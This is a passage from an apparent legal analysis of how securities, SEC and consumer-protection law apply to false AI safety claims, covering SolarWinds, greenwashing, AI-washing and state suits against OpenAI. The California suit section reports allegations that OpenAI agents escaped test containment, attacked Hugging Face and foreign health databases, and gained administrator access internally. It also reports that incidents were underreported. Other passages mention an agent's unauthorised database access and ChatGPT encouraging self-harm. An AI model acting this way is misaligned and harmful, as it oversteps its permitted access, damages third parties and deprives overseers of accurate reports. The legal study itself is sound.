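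Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the case in July 2024. Mondaq's *SEC Dismisses Cyber Disclosure Case Against SolarWinds and CISO* reports that he treated the company's other statements before the attack as puffery, found its first announcements of the attack not misleading, and held that the law on internal accounting controls did not cover cybersecurity. But he let the claim over the Security Statement proceed and found that the SEC had adequately alleged that Brown acted with scienter. When SolarWinds objected that the page was for customers, Engelmayer answered that investors could read a public website too. The same reasoning could apply to a system card or a safety framework.

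The claim never went to trial. The parties told the court in July 2025 that they had settled in principle, but in November the SEC dropped the case with no settlement conditions except a waiver of claims against the government, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SolarWinds Dismissed* (2025). In its announcement, *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025), the SEC attributed the decision only to "the exercise of its discretion". The law firm McGuireWoods noted in *SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark Enforcement Action Against SolarWinds and Its CISO* (2025) that the parties did not explain what had changed since July.

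The evidence may have been part of the reason. Brown had not drafted the Security Statement, and SolarWinds published it nearly a year before its IPO, when it had no public investors to deceive. Morrison Foerster's *The SEC Backs Down in Landmark Cybersecurity Enforcement Case Against SolarWinds* argues that these facts would have made intent, or even negligence, hard to prove. The 2024 ruling still stands, but it is one trial judge's decision and does not bind other courts.

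### Three sentences put to the test

Imagine that an AI developer with publicly traded shares puts three sentences on its website.

"We take safety seriously" is puffery. Investors probably could not sue over it, even if they had an email in which the chief executive called safety a waste of time, because the statement is too vague to rely on.

"We believe our safeguards are sufficient" is an opinion, so an accident would not prove it false. But suppose the company's testers had broken through the safeguards in an afternoon and its safety team had unanimously opposed the release. A reasonable investor would assume that the company's own tests supported its opinion, so leaving out these facts would probably make the statement misleading. Leaving out an objection from one tester out of ten probably would not.

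"We test every model before internal use" is a statement of fact. If staff used a research model for three weeks before anyone tested it, the statement was false. Investors might not care about a minor model, but they would care if it then broke into another company's systems, as OpenAI's models did at Hugging Face. To prove fraud, they would also need evidence that the people responsible for the statement knew about the gap or ignored clear signs of it, such as a weekly list of untested models. The share price would also have to fall when the truth came out. If the company had put the same statement in its IPO prospectus, investors suing under Section 11 would not have to prove that anyone knew about the gap or ignored signs of it.

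Witnesses from inside the company can be decisive with factual claims like this one. Alston & Bird (2025), another law firm, describes an AI case in which a court largely credited allegations about manual computations that took 100 IT employees to maintain, because IT and supply-chain staff corroborated them.

### AI developers that have sold shares to the public

These rules now apply to most of the leading American developers. Alphabet (which owns Google DeepMind), Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia have been public for years. SpaceX, which owns xAI, went public in June 2026. Anthropic followed on 19 November, raising a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Section 11 limits damages to what the shares sold for in the offering, so the limit for Anthropic is very high.

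Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that Anthropic's registration statement contains 69,800 words of risk factors, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. The risks include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. An investor who received this warning will struggle to claim that Anthropic hid the general danger. But Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic plays down both the danger and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

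The most specific disclosure concerns Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic warned in an amendment filed on 2 November that it "may imminently meet" the policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). In another amendment on 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress rather than its observations of current models.

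The change from "may" to "has" matters legally. Federal appeals judges in California have let investors sue Alphabet and Facebook for describing risks as hypothetical when they had allegedly already occurred. Facebook had warned that outsiders could misuse its users' data after the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had already done so. If Anthropic had kept "may" after concluding that it had crossed the threshold, buyers could have made a similar argument under Section 11. Its actual statement rests largely on expectations, so a challenge would probably have to meet the *Omnicare* test for opinions.

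METR found that Anthropic's August risk report understated AI's speed-up, but this would be a weaker basis for a suit. The report was not a registration statement, and by the time public investors could buy shares, METR had published its criticism and Anthropic had amended its filing. Anyone who bought shares privately in between would still have to show a loss, and news of faster progress might well have raised their value.

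Public shareholders have few other ways to make Anthropic follow its policy. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that a company owned by the founders holds 50.1% of the votes on general matters and that a trust generally elects the majority of the board. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects. An investor who loses money because Anthropic delays a dangerous model cannot easily claim to have been deceived, since Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) disclosed this duty on its cover.

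### Investors in private companies

Rule 10b-5 also covers shares that do not trade publicly. The SEC used it in 2018 against Theranos, a private company that had raised more than $700 million with false claims about its blood tests. Section 11, by contrast, would cover a statement by OpenAI, for example, only if it appeared in the company's own registration statement.

Courts do not presume that investors in a private company relied on a false statement, because there is no efficient market price to reflect it. Each investor has to prove that it relied on the statement when it bought. A large fund can do this if it asked about safety before investing and kept the answer. It can also bargain for a written warranty that the company follows its safety framework, and sue for breach of contract if it doesn't, without proving intent. But buyers often disclaim reliance on anything outside the investment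 contract, which could exclude the published framework.

### Harm to the public and loss to shareholders

The pedestrian in San Francisco could sue Cruise for her injuries, but not under Rule 10b-5, because she had not bought GM shares in reliance on Cruise's statements. GM's investors sued over share price falls of about 2.3%, 4.8% and 3%. If the price had not fallen, the investors would have had no claim, regardless of how serious her injuries were.

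An AI company could lie about its safeguards and cause serious harm without its shareholders losing anything. Suppose criminals use its model to shut down a hospital. The hospital and its patients bear the damage, while the company's shares might rise if the attack shows how capable the model is. Shareholders lose money when customers leave, regulators intervene or victims win compensation, and these losses may be far smaller than the harm. If a catastrophe bankrupted the company, little money would be left for anyone who sued.

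Even a successful suit often takes money from the wrong people. The company or its insurer usually pays the settlement, so current shareholders bear much of the cost of compensating investors who bought shares at an inflated price, and the executives who made the statement may pay nothing.

*Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) argues that AI companies should publish a second prospectus about the risks to people other than investors. This could give investors more statements to test, but harmed members of the public would still need a law other than securities law to sue over a false statement.

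## What did the SEC's cases over ESG and AI claims achieve?

Since 2022 the SEC has acted against asset managers that exaggerated how responsibly they invested and companies that made exaggerated claims about their AI. The SEC does not have to prove that shareholders lost money. Several of these firms corrected or dropped their claims, but it is much less clear whether they changed their practices.

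### Five asset managers

ESG investing considers environmental, social and governance issues, and a firm is greenwashing when it overstates how much ESG investing it does. The SEC formed a task force on ESG in March 2021. The five firms below later settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

| Firm | Claim | What the SEC found | Legal basis | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BNY Mellon, May 2022 | All investments in certain funds had undergone an ESG quality review | Many had no review score when the funds bought them | Misstatement and compliance rules | $1.5 million |
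| Goldman Sachs, November 2022 | Staff completed an ESG questionnaire on each company before selecting it | Staff completed many of them afterwards | Compliance rule only | $4 million |
| DWS, September 2023 | Analysts had to consider important ESG factors | DWS lacked adequate controls to ensure that they did | Misstatement and compliance rules | $19 million |
| WisdomTree, October 2024 | Three funds excluded fossil fuels and tobacco "regardless of revenue measures" | They held companies involved in coal, gas and tobacco sales | Misstatement and compliance rules | $4 million |
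| Invesco, November 2024 | 70–94% of its parent company's assets were "ESG integrated" | Much of this was in passive funds that did not consider ESG | Misstatement, advertising and compliance rules | $17.5 million |

All these rules apply to investment advisers, and most come from the Investment Advisers Act of 1940. The misstatement rules resemble Rule 10b-5, but the SEC only has to prove negligence. The compliance rule requires advisers to adopt and implement written policies reasonably designed to prevent violations of the Act. The SEC (2022) charged Goldman under this rule alone, so it could penalise the firm for not following its own procedures without proving that Goldman had misled anyone. AI developers have no equivalent duty under securities law to follow their safety frameworks.

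WisdomTree's problem came partly from its suppliers. It bought data that allegedly did not screen companies as strictly as its prospectuses promised (McCabe, Roy and McGinnis, 2024, *Recent Action Shows SEC Enforcement Still Focused on ESG*). At Invesco, senior staff said that classifying passive funds as ESG integrated was problematic, but nothing changed, according to the law firm Simpson Thacher (2025). The SEC (2024) found that Invesco had no written definition of ESG integration. This did not protect Invesco, because the percentage it gave for ESG integration included funds that no sensible definition would cover.

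The fines bore little relation to the assets involved. WisdomTree's fine was almost 3% of the $138 million its three funds held in 2020. DWS's fine was less than 0.03% of the roughly $70 billion in its American subsidiary's mutual funds and retail accounts, excluding dedicated ESG funds.

### DWS: a policy that nobody could show was working

In 2018 DWS, a German asset manager majority-owned by Deutsche Bank, adopted a policy that required analysts to include important ESG factors in their valuation models, recommendations and research notes, and supervisors to monitor whether they did. Its American subsidiary had the policy on its website from January 2019 and cited the research requirements in more than a dozen bids for clients' business.

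According to the SEC's *In the Matter of DWS Investment Management Americas, Inc* (2023), some senior portfolio managers at the firm did not know about the policy or were unsure whether it applied to them. DWS had software that graded thousands of companies and other issuers on ESG from A to F, but no formal way to confirm that staff had consulted the grades. The template for research reports had no required field for the ESG factors an analyst had considered. In 2018 and 2019, the team that was supposed to check the reports consisted of one employee in Frankfurt, who checked them occasionally. Some research supervisors later said they lacked the resources for monitoring and thought it was that team's job.

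In late 2020 the team examined a sample of that year's notes more systematically and found that only about 54% of the notes on shares and 21% of those on bonds mentioned ESG criteria. DWS nevertheless left the policy on its website and did not revise its answers to prospective clients. It also left online a paid 2019 magazine article, "When ESG is in your DNA", in which an executive said every DWS investment team used the grading software. The firm's marketing reviewers had changed "every" to "most" before publication, but the magazine printed "every" and DWS did not notice.

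In its *Statement following U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission Settlements*, DWS stressed that the SEC had not found any intent to defraud or any failure by staff to consider ESG. It said the problem was a lack of procedures to show that staff documented ESG consistently. This reading of the order is fair but incomplete. An analyst can consider a mining company's pollution without writing it down, but DWS had also promised supervision, and its own sample gave it good reason to doubt that the supervision worked.

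It was therefore enough for the SEC that DWS told clients its staff had to follow the policy, while its managers had no reliable way to know whether staff were following it. The SEC did not need to establish what any analyst had considered. A regulator with a similar rule for AI could act against a developer that could not show whether its teams followed its safety framework, without proving that they had skipped a particular test.

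### AI-washing

AI-washing means overstating what a product's AI does, or whether it uses AI at all. These are four of the SEC's main cases.

| Company | Claim | What the SEC found or alleged | Legal basis | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia, March 2024 | Its AI used clients' data to predict which companies would do well | It did not have the AI capabilities it claimed | Advisers Act, including its advertising rule | $225,000 |
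| Global Predictions, March 2024 | It was the "first regulated AI financial advisor" | The claim was false | Advisers Act, including its advertising rule | $175,000 |
| Presto, January 2025 | Its product eliminated human order taking | People entered most or all of the orders | Negligent misstatement, reporting and disclosure-control rules | None |
| Nate's founder, April 2025 | Its app completed purchases with AI | Contract workers allegedly entered orders by hand | Rule 10b-5 and the Securities Act's fraud provisions | Case pending |

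The SEC (2024) settled with Delphia and Global Predictions, two small investment advisers, and neither admitted the findings. Presto was a listed company, and its case shows more about how a false claim can persist inside one.

Presto sold restaurants a system for taking drive-through orders. Until September 2022, every unit in commercial use ran on technology from another company, Hi Auto, though Presto called the technology its own. Presto then introduced a version with its own speech recognition. Between October 2022 and May 2023, it said in five registration statements that the product eliminated human order taking. But according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), the software only turned speech into text, and workers in places such as the Philippines and India entered every order. A more advanced version, which Presto began testing in June 2023, still needed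 those workers for about 70% of orders.

Presto also reported that more than 95% of orders went through without intervention, but it counted only intervention by restaurant staff, not by the workers abroad. Several executives saw the problem, and one complained in January 2023 that Presto was advertising its accuracy to investors without disclosing that "AI is doing NONE of the work".

Presto corrected its statements only after it learned of the SEC's investigation, and it took three attempts. In October 2023 it disclosed Hi Auto's role and that the workers existed. In November it announced that over 70% of orders needed human help. In December it explained that this figure applied only to the few restaurants testing the newer version, and that at most locations every order needed human help.

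DWS had a written policy but did not check that staff followed it. Presto had no established process for reviewing its filings, and nobody there was formally responsible for their accuracy. The SEC took Presto's financial condition into account and did not fine it. A week before the order, Presto Automation (2025) had announced the sale of its product, technology and team to a new private company.

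The case over Nate, a privately held shopping start-up, is the first AI disclosure case to head towards trial. In *Alberto Saniger Mantinan, a/k/a Albert Saniger* (2025), the SEC alleges that the founder raised more than $42 million by telling investors that the app bought goods without human involvement. Prosecutors have brought a parallel criminal case. According to Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* (2026), the government alleges that the true automation rate was "effectively zero" and that Saniger prioritised investors' orders so that the app would seem to work smoothly. He has pleaded not guilty. Because the earlier companies settled, no court has yet decided how far the SEC's approach to AI-washing extends.

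In 2026 the SEC has also pursued alleged investment scams that used claims about AI to attract investors. In May, the SEC (2026) charged a Texas man with raising about $12.3 million from some 150 investors, partly by promising to trade cryptocurrency with AI bots. Romero (2026) reports in *Fake signals, frozen accounts* that by October the SEC had also sued over an allegedly fake AI trading platform that took $12.5 million from more than 300 people.

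### Vale and Boeing: false reassurance about physical danger

Two other SEC cases are closer to a dispute over AI safety, because the companies had reassured the public about something that could kill people.

In January 2019 a dam holding mining waste collapsed at Brumadinho in Brazil and killed 270 people. Its owner, Vale, had told investors in its sustainability reports that it followed the "strictest international practices" and that all its dams had certificates of stability. The SEC sued in April 2022, alleging that Vale had known for years that the dam fell short of international safety standards, had manipulated safety audits and had obtained fraudulent certificates. Vale at first denied the allegations, then settled in March 2023 for $55.9 million, including a $25 million penalty.

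The SEC's case against Boeing concerned what the company said after a 737 MAX crashed in October 2018. Investigators soon linked the crash to MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down. The SEC found that Boeing and its chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, knew MCAS posed a continuing safety problem when Boeing called the MAX "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies". Another MAX crashed in March 2019, bringing the deaths to 346. Boeing then assured the public there had been no gaps in the certification of MCAS, although it had information to the contrary. In September 2022 Boeing agreed to pay $200 million, about one day's revenue, and Muilenburg $1 million. Neither admitted nor denied the findings.

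The Boeing and Vale cases establish that the SEC will treat a specific safety claim as important to investors, even in a sustainability report or a press release. But the SEC settled with Boeing and sued Vale more than three years after the deaths in the 737 MAX crashes and the dam collapse. By then the Federal Aviation Administration had grounded the MAX for 20 months and required changes to MCAS, its flight-control software, and Brazil had banned the type of dam that collapsed. Any improvement in the safety of the aircraft or the dams owes far more to those measures than to the SEC.

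### Did the companies change their practice or their wording?

The clearest changes were in how companies worded their claims. Presto rewrote its disclosures while people continued to enter most of the orders. Global Predictions said it had clarified its marketing about how it used AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Fines Two Firms for Bogus Artificial Intelligence Claims* (2024). WisdomTree liquidated its three funds in February 2024, eight months before it settled (Benjamin, 2024, *SEC Fines WisdomTree $4M for ETF Greenwashing*). Closing the funds ended the false claim but did not produce a fund that kept the promise.

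DWS is the best example of a change in procedure. In September 2021 it added a section to its research template requiring analysts to assess each investment from an ESG perspective and list the most important factors. The next month it clarified which supervisors were responsible for monitoring. DWS said the SEC's examination lasted two years, so these changes came at around the time it began. However, DWS had found the gaps itself in 2020 and might have fixed them anyway. A compulsory section also ensures only that analysts write something about ESG. To find out whether they invested differently, someone would have to compare their decisions before and after the change with those of similar firms that the SEC had not investigated.

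The Goldman settlement cannot have ended the failures that the SEC found, because they ended in February 2020, more than a year before the SEC formed its ESG task force and almost three years before the settlement.

Enforcement might also influence companies that the SEC never sued. *The Deterrence Effects of SEC Enforcement and Class Action Litigation* (Jennings, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2011) found that companies manipulated their earnings less after the SEC or investors took action against others in their industry. That is encouraging, but it concerns manipulation that researchers can estimate from published accounts. Although they could similarly check a fund's published holdings for coal companies, they could not tell from outside whether an analyst had considered ESG risks, or whether an AI developer had tested a model before letting staff use it.

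### The SEC's new priorities, and the private suits

The SEC disbanded its ESG task force in 2024, although it settled with WisdomTree and Invesco afterwards. It lost a significant part of its workforce in 2025, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn (2026). AI fraud remained on its agenda, and in February 2025 it replaced its crypto and cyber unit with one that also covers fraud involving AI and other new technologies. David Woodcock, who now heads enforcement, describes his approach as "back to basics", with a focus on fraud in share offerings, accounting and disclosure.

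In October 2026 Woodcock told Reuters that the SEC was reviewing what AI companies disclose to investors (EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026)). Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures* reports that the targets he has named include schemes that use AI to deceive people on social media and companies that do not properly disclose how they use AI. PYMNTS's *SEC’s AI Disclosure Scrutiny Meets Growing Unease Over Infrastructure Financing* (2026) reports that the review comes amid growing concern about spending on AI infrastructure and about circular financing, in which AI companies and their suppliers fund one another's purchases. A company's failure to follow its safety framework might count as a disclosure problem, but the SEC does not appear to be looking mainly for such failures.

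Settlements may also become less informative. In May 2026 the SEC dropped its 1972 policy of settling only with defendants who agreed not to publicly deny the allegations, according to the law firm Nutter (2026). DWS was bound by that policy when it settled in 2023. A company in its position could now pay the fine and still publicly dispute the findings, and outsiders would have no trial record to help them judge who was right.

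Investors have continued to sue on their own. Cornerstone Research, a consultancy that tracks securities class actions, counted 16 AI-related filings in 2025, one more than in 2024. A lawyer writing in Fortune (2026) cited 51 over five years, a large majority of which alleged that companies had overstated or misrepresented their AI capabilities. These numbers are not evidence that false claims have become more or less common, because far more companies now make claims about AI.

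Some of the suits have moved forward or settled. In 2023 a federal judge in Ohio let investors proceed with part of their case against Upstart, which they accused of exaggerating how well its AI lending model adjusted to changes in the economy. Opendoor, which buys and sells homes, agreed in 2025 to pay $39 million to settle claims that it had overstated what its pricing algorithm could do.

### How well the cases fit AI safety

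None of the SEC's AI cases described here concerned a developer's safety practice. Quinn Emanuel surveyed the SEC's AI cases up to June 2026 and found that in each, a company claimed its technology could do something that it could not do, or could do only by undisclosed means.

One of those cases involved claims fairly similar to a false system card. Kubient, an advertising company, sold AI software for detecting fraudulent views of online adverts. Its IPO documents reported impressive results for the software, but the SEC alleged that Kubient had produced them without analysing any real data. Its former chief executive pleaded guilty in a related criminal case and was sentenced to a year and a day in prison. An AI developer that told investors about safety tests it had never run could face the same kind of case.

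The SEC would find it harder to penalise AI companies for less blatant departures from their safety commitments. It could penalise Goldman for completing questionnaires late because investment advisers must implement their compliance policies. It also inspects advisers, and its case against BNY Mellon (2022) resulted from an examination. It has no comparable role in checking AI companies' safety work. Listed developers must have controls over the accuracy of their SEC filings, as Presto should have had, but that requirement does not oblige them to follow a safety framework.

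Companies that engage in AI-washing exaggerate what their technology can do, so investors pay too much for their shares. A developer that wanted to avoid its own safety rules would instead have reason to understate how capable its model was. METR found, for example, that Anthropic's August report had understated AI's effect on the pace of research. Investors who believed such a statement might pay too little for the shares and profit when the truth came out. The SEC would still have to show that the understatement mattered to them as investors.

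## Can consumer-protection law reach false safety claims?

Consumer-protection law lets governments act on false statements even when no investor lost money. In 2026 at least ten American states used it to sue OpenAI, partly over the company's public statements about safety. These suits are at an early stage, so the legal theory is easier to judge than the results.

### What counts as deception

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer-protection agency, set out its test for deception in a 1983 policy statement. A claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they choose or do. The FTC presumes that express claims and claims about health and safety are material.

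The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone, that anyone believed the claim, or that anyone lost money. Suppose a developer sincerely but wrongly tells customers that a separate team tests every model before release. Investors suing under Rule 10b-5 would probably lose, because an honest mistake is not scienter. The FTC could still win if the claim was likely to influence which chatbot people paid for.

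Every state has a similar law. California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and "fraudulent" means only that the practice is likely to deceive the public.

| | Rule 10b-5, investors | FTC Act, the FTC | UCL, attorney general | UCL, private plaintiffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Knowledge or recklessness | Unnecessary | Unnecessary | Unnecessary |
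| Reliance | Necessary, often presumed | Unnecessary | Unnecessary | Their own, if they complain of a false statement |
| Loss | Necessary | Unnecessary | Unnecessary | Some money or property |
| Money available | Damages | Usually no fine for a first violation | Up to $2,500 per violation, and restitution | Restitution |

The FTC's main weakness is its limited power to make companies pay for deceiving consumers. It generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement, and in 2021 the Supreme Court ended its usual way of getting refunds for consumers. The agency normally negotiates a consent order and seeks fines if the company breaks it. Google, for example, settled with the FTC in 2011 over privacy promises, then paid $22.5 million in 2012 for breaching that settlement. An order can also require outside assessments, as the FTC's order on Facebook's privacy practices did.

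### Can the FTC enforce voluntary pledges?

Seven AI companies made their commitments at the White House in July 2023. Four days later, *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t “Just Voluntary”* (2023) argued that the FTC could enforce them, though critics had complained that nobody could. A company doesn't have to make a promise, but breaking one it has made to consumers can be deceptive, whether it was in a privacy policy, a blog post or a speech. The FTC had already brought many cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow the US-EU Safe Harbor, a voluntary programme for transferring Europeans' data to the United States.

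According to the article, words like "developing" and "prioritizing" left the AI companies leeway, but some of the commitments were definite enough to enforce immediately, including those to test for listed risks and to report what a system can and cannot do.

The Safe Harbor cases support the principle, but they were much easier to prove. Many of the companies had let their certification lapse, which the FTC could discover by checking a list. To show that a developer skipped a safety test, the FTC would need the developer's internal records, which it has the power to demand. However, most of its privacy cases ended in settlements, so courts have seldom examined the limits of its legal theory.

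The article predicted that the FTC would probably enforce the pledges. More than three years later, the FTC does not appear to have brought a case over them, although it was investigating OpenAI by July 2023. Its closest AI case may be the one against Evolv, which sold AI scanners to schools. In 2024 the FTC alleged that Evolv had exaggerated how well the scanners detected weapons, and Evolv agreed to stop making unsupported claims and to let some schools cancel their contracts. Evolv's claims were about what its product could do, like those in the SEC's AI-washing cases.

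The FTC has since become less likely to try something more ambitious, though state attorneys general have done more. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for a review of the FTC's earlier investigations and orders to find any that unduly burdened AI innovation. That December, the FTC cancelled one of its AI consent orders.

### California against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026 over the July attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured users and the public that it had appropriate safeguards throughout development, including robust monitoring and test environments strong enough to stop a model from breaking out.

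Bonta alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards from experimental models, ignored or missed signs that its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little human direction) had escaped in the weeks before the attack, and broke its own internal policies. He also alleges that OpenAI's agents attacked other targets, including foreign government databases of health information, and gained administrator access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

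One particularly specific allegation is that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If OpenAI presented the 27 as a full list, that would be a fairly clear deception. If it presented them as examples, or found the rest later, the gap would be much weaker evidence of deception.

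Bonta got the higher figure before he sued. He had served a subpoena on OpenAI on 30 September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Investors cannot subpoena a company before they sue. But a subpoena does not guarantee cooperation. Bonta complains that OpenAI sent him mostly public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

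OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singles out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI also told CNBC that it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI took most of these steps after July, so they do not answer the charge that its earlier assurances were false. Sharing a problem with other labs is not a defence to deception either, because a company can disclose the problem.

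The state wants the court to end the alleged practices and to order restitution, the surrender of any profits from the practices, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. The total would depend on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted incidents, 80 of them would cost each defendant $200,000. If it counted every time a Californian received a misleading statement, a million of them would cost each defendant up to $2.5 billion. There is some precedent for the second method in a 2022 California appeals court decision, which upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 for each deceptive communication.

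California Attorney General Bonta also argues that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning it interferes with rights a whole community shares. His office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments". The nuisance claim could succeed even if every statement OpenAI made was true. It could also achieve more. A company can comply with an order against deception by deleting the false sentence, but to comply with an order to end a nuisance, OpenAI would have to change how it tests its models. Californian courts have used nuisance law against manufacturers that promoted lead paint for homes knowing it was dangerous, but nobody knows whether they will extend it to AI research.

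### Does California rely on its AI safety law?

The complaint's title page lists only the UCL and the nuisance statute, and SB 53 does not appear in its introduction, although that law looks like an obvious basis for the suit. SB 53 is a California law that requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks. It also prohibits misleading statements about compliance, as Fortune noted in February. The state could still use SB 53 indirectly, because a breach of another statute can count as an "unlawful" practice under the UCL.

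Bonta may have preferred the broader UCL because SB 53 is about catastrophic risks, such as incidents causing $1 billion in property damage. The attack on Hugging Face was far less severe. Under the UCL, he can challenge a false assurance about monitoring without connecting it to a catastrophe.

### The suits over ChatGPT

Eight other states had already sued OpenAI in October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt themselves or others. Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

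The states also allege that OpenAI misled people into thinking ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing, according to the Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). Idaho blames OpenAI for "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse", an unusual allegation in a consumer case. The eight states are suing under laws that generally allow court orders and civil penalties.

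OpenAI answered that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and works with outside experts. It said teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on it on average. In August it had introduced a version for teenagers with stronger safeguards, and the Associated Press noted that all the states' allegations might date from before then. That could weaken the case for new court orders, but it would not excuse earlier deception. The advocacy group Common Sense Media has reported that some protections in the new version do not work as intended.

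The Florida Attorney General sued OpenAI and Sam Altman personally on 1 June. The ten counts include deceptive practices, negligence and public nuisance, and the state wants up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). To get that penalty under Florida law, the state must prove that the defendant knew or should have known the practice was deceptive. Florida also wants the court to declare the marketing and sale of ChatGPT in the state a public nuisance, according to the privacy group EPIC. On 28 September, the state asked for a temporary injunction, which would restrict OpenAI before a trial (Digital Policy Alert, 2026).

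More suits may follow. A group of attorneys general served OpenAI with a joint subpoena on 12 June, according to *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation* in the legal newsletter theinnovationattorney. One attorney general usually leads such an investigation and shares the evidence with the rest, so even a small state can take part.

### The nonprofits against five developers

On 12 November four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the UCL. Their lead lawyer, Matthew Platkin, was New Jersey's attorney general until early 2026. The nonprofits are seeking an injunction but no money. According to the title of Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026), the aim is to stop the development of advanced AI systems.

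Unlike the states, the nonprofits quote the companies' statements mainly because they think those statements are true. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* cites Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who puts the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at about 25%. It also cites Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The nonprofits argue that the companies know they cannot reliably control their systems and have no realistic plan to prevent harm. Their examples of harm are an AI agent's unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database and a false report to the Philadelphia police.

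This case concerns dangerous conduct, and winning it would not establish that any company had lied. A court would also have to be willing to halt much of an industry under a general law on business practices. A narrower order, such as one requiring better containment during tests, seems more realistic.

### Vague promises

Consumer law also allows puffery, so "We take safety seriously" would probably be safe. But companies have less protection when their wording is ambiguous. The FTC considers the net impression a statement leaves on an ordinary consumer. If reasonable people could read the statement in two ways and one is false, the company is responsible for the false one. Under that test, OpenAI's defence over GPT-5.3-Codex would fail if its critics' reading of the framework was also reasonable.

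However, ordinary consumers don't read safety frameworks. The FTC judges a statement aimed at specialists by how those specialists would understand it, and they might know about OpenAI's interpretation. A plain sentence on a product page is therefore a better target for a consumer-protection claim than a technical rule in a long document.

### Do customers care about internal testing?

The July attack harmed Hugging Face, and OpenAI's most relevant assurances concerned research models that customers could not use. Someone who pays for ChatGPT to help with essays may not care how OpenAI contains those models. If the assurances would not have affected any reasonable customer's decision, they were not material, even if they were false.

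False safety claims can matter to customers for two reasons. Businesses that give OpenAI's agents access to their own systems need to know whether OpenAI notices when agents misbehave. Customers can also care about how a company makes a product, even when the product works perfectly. In *Kwikset* (2011), the California Supreme Court let people sue over locks falsely labelled "Made in U.S.A." because some buyers would not have bought them otherwise. California could argue that some people would likewise refuse to pay a company that was careless with dangerous experiments. That argument would be more convincing with evidence, such as a survey of subscribers or records of customers asking about containment before they signed.

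This point is easier for the eight states because the alleged victims used ChatGPT and the disputed claim was about how ChatGPT was tested.

### Who can sue

Anyone could once sue on behalf of the public under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL). Voters ended that in 2004, and a private plaintiff must now have lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging. A subscriber who paid for ChatGPT because of a false safety claim could meet that requirement, but fear of a catastrophe is not enough.

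The nonprofits' best route is probably *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), in which the California Supreme Court held that an organisation can have standing if it diverts staff time to counter a practice that threatens its mission, and not just to prepare a lawsuit. A group that spent months helping schools deal with harmful chatbots might meet that test. But each nonprofit, unlike an attorney general, would have to connect its spending to the unlawful practices of the companies it is suing, which is harder for a general campaign against AI risk.

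### Free speech

The First Amendment does not protect false commercial speech, but it strongly protects speech on public issues, even when some of it is wrong. Companies' statements about AI safety are often both commercial speech and speech on a public issue. The most relevant precedent involved Nike, which had used press releases and letters to newspapers and universities to answer accusations about sweatshops. Marc Kasky, an activist, sued under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), alleging that Nike's answers were false.

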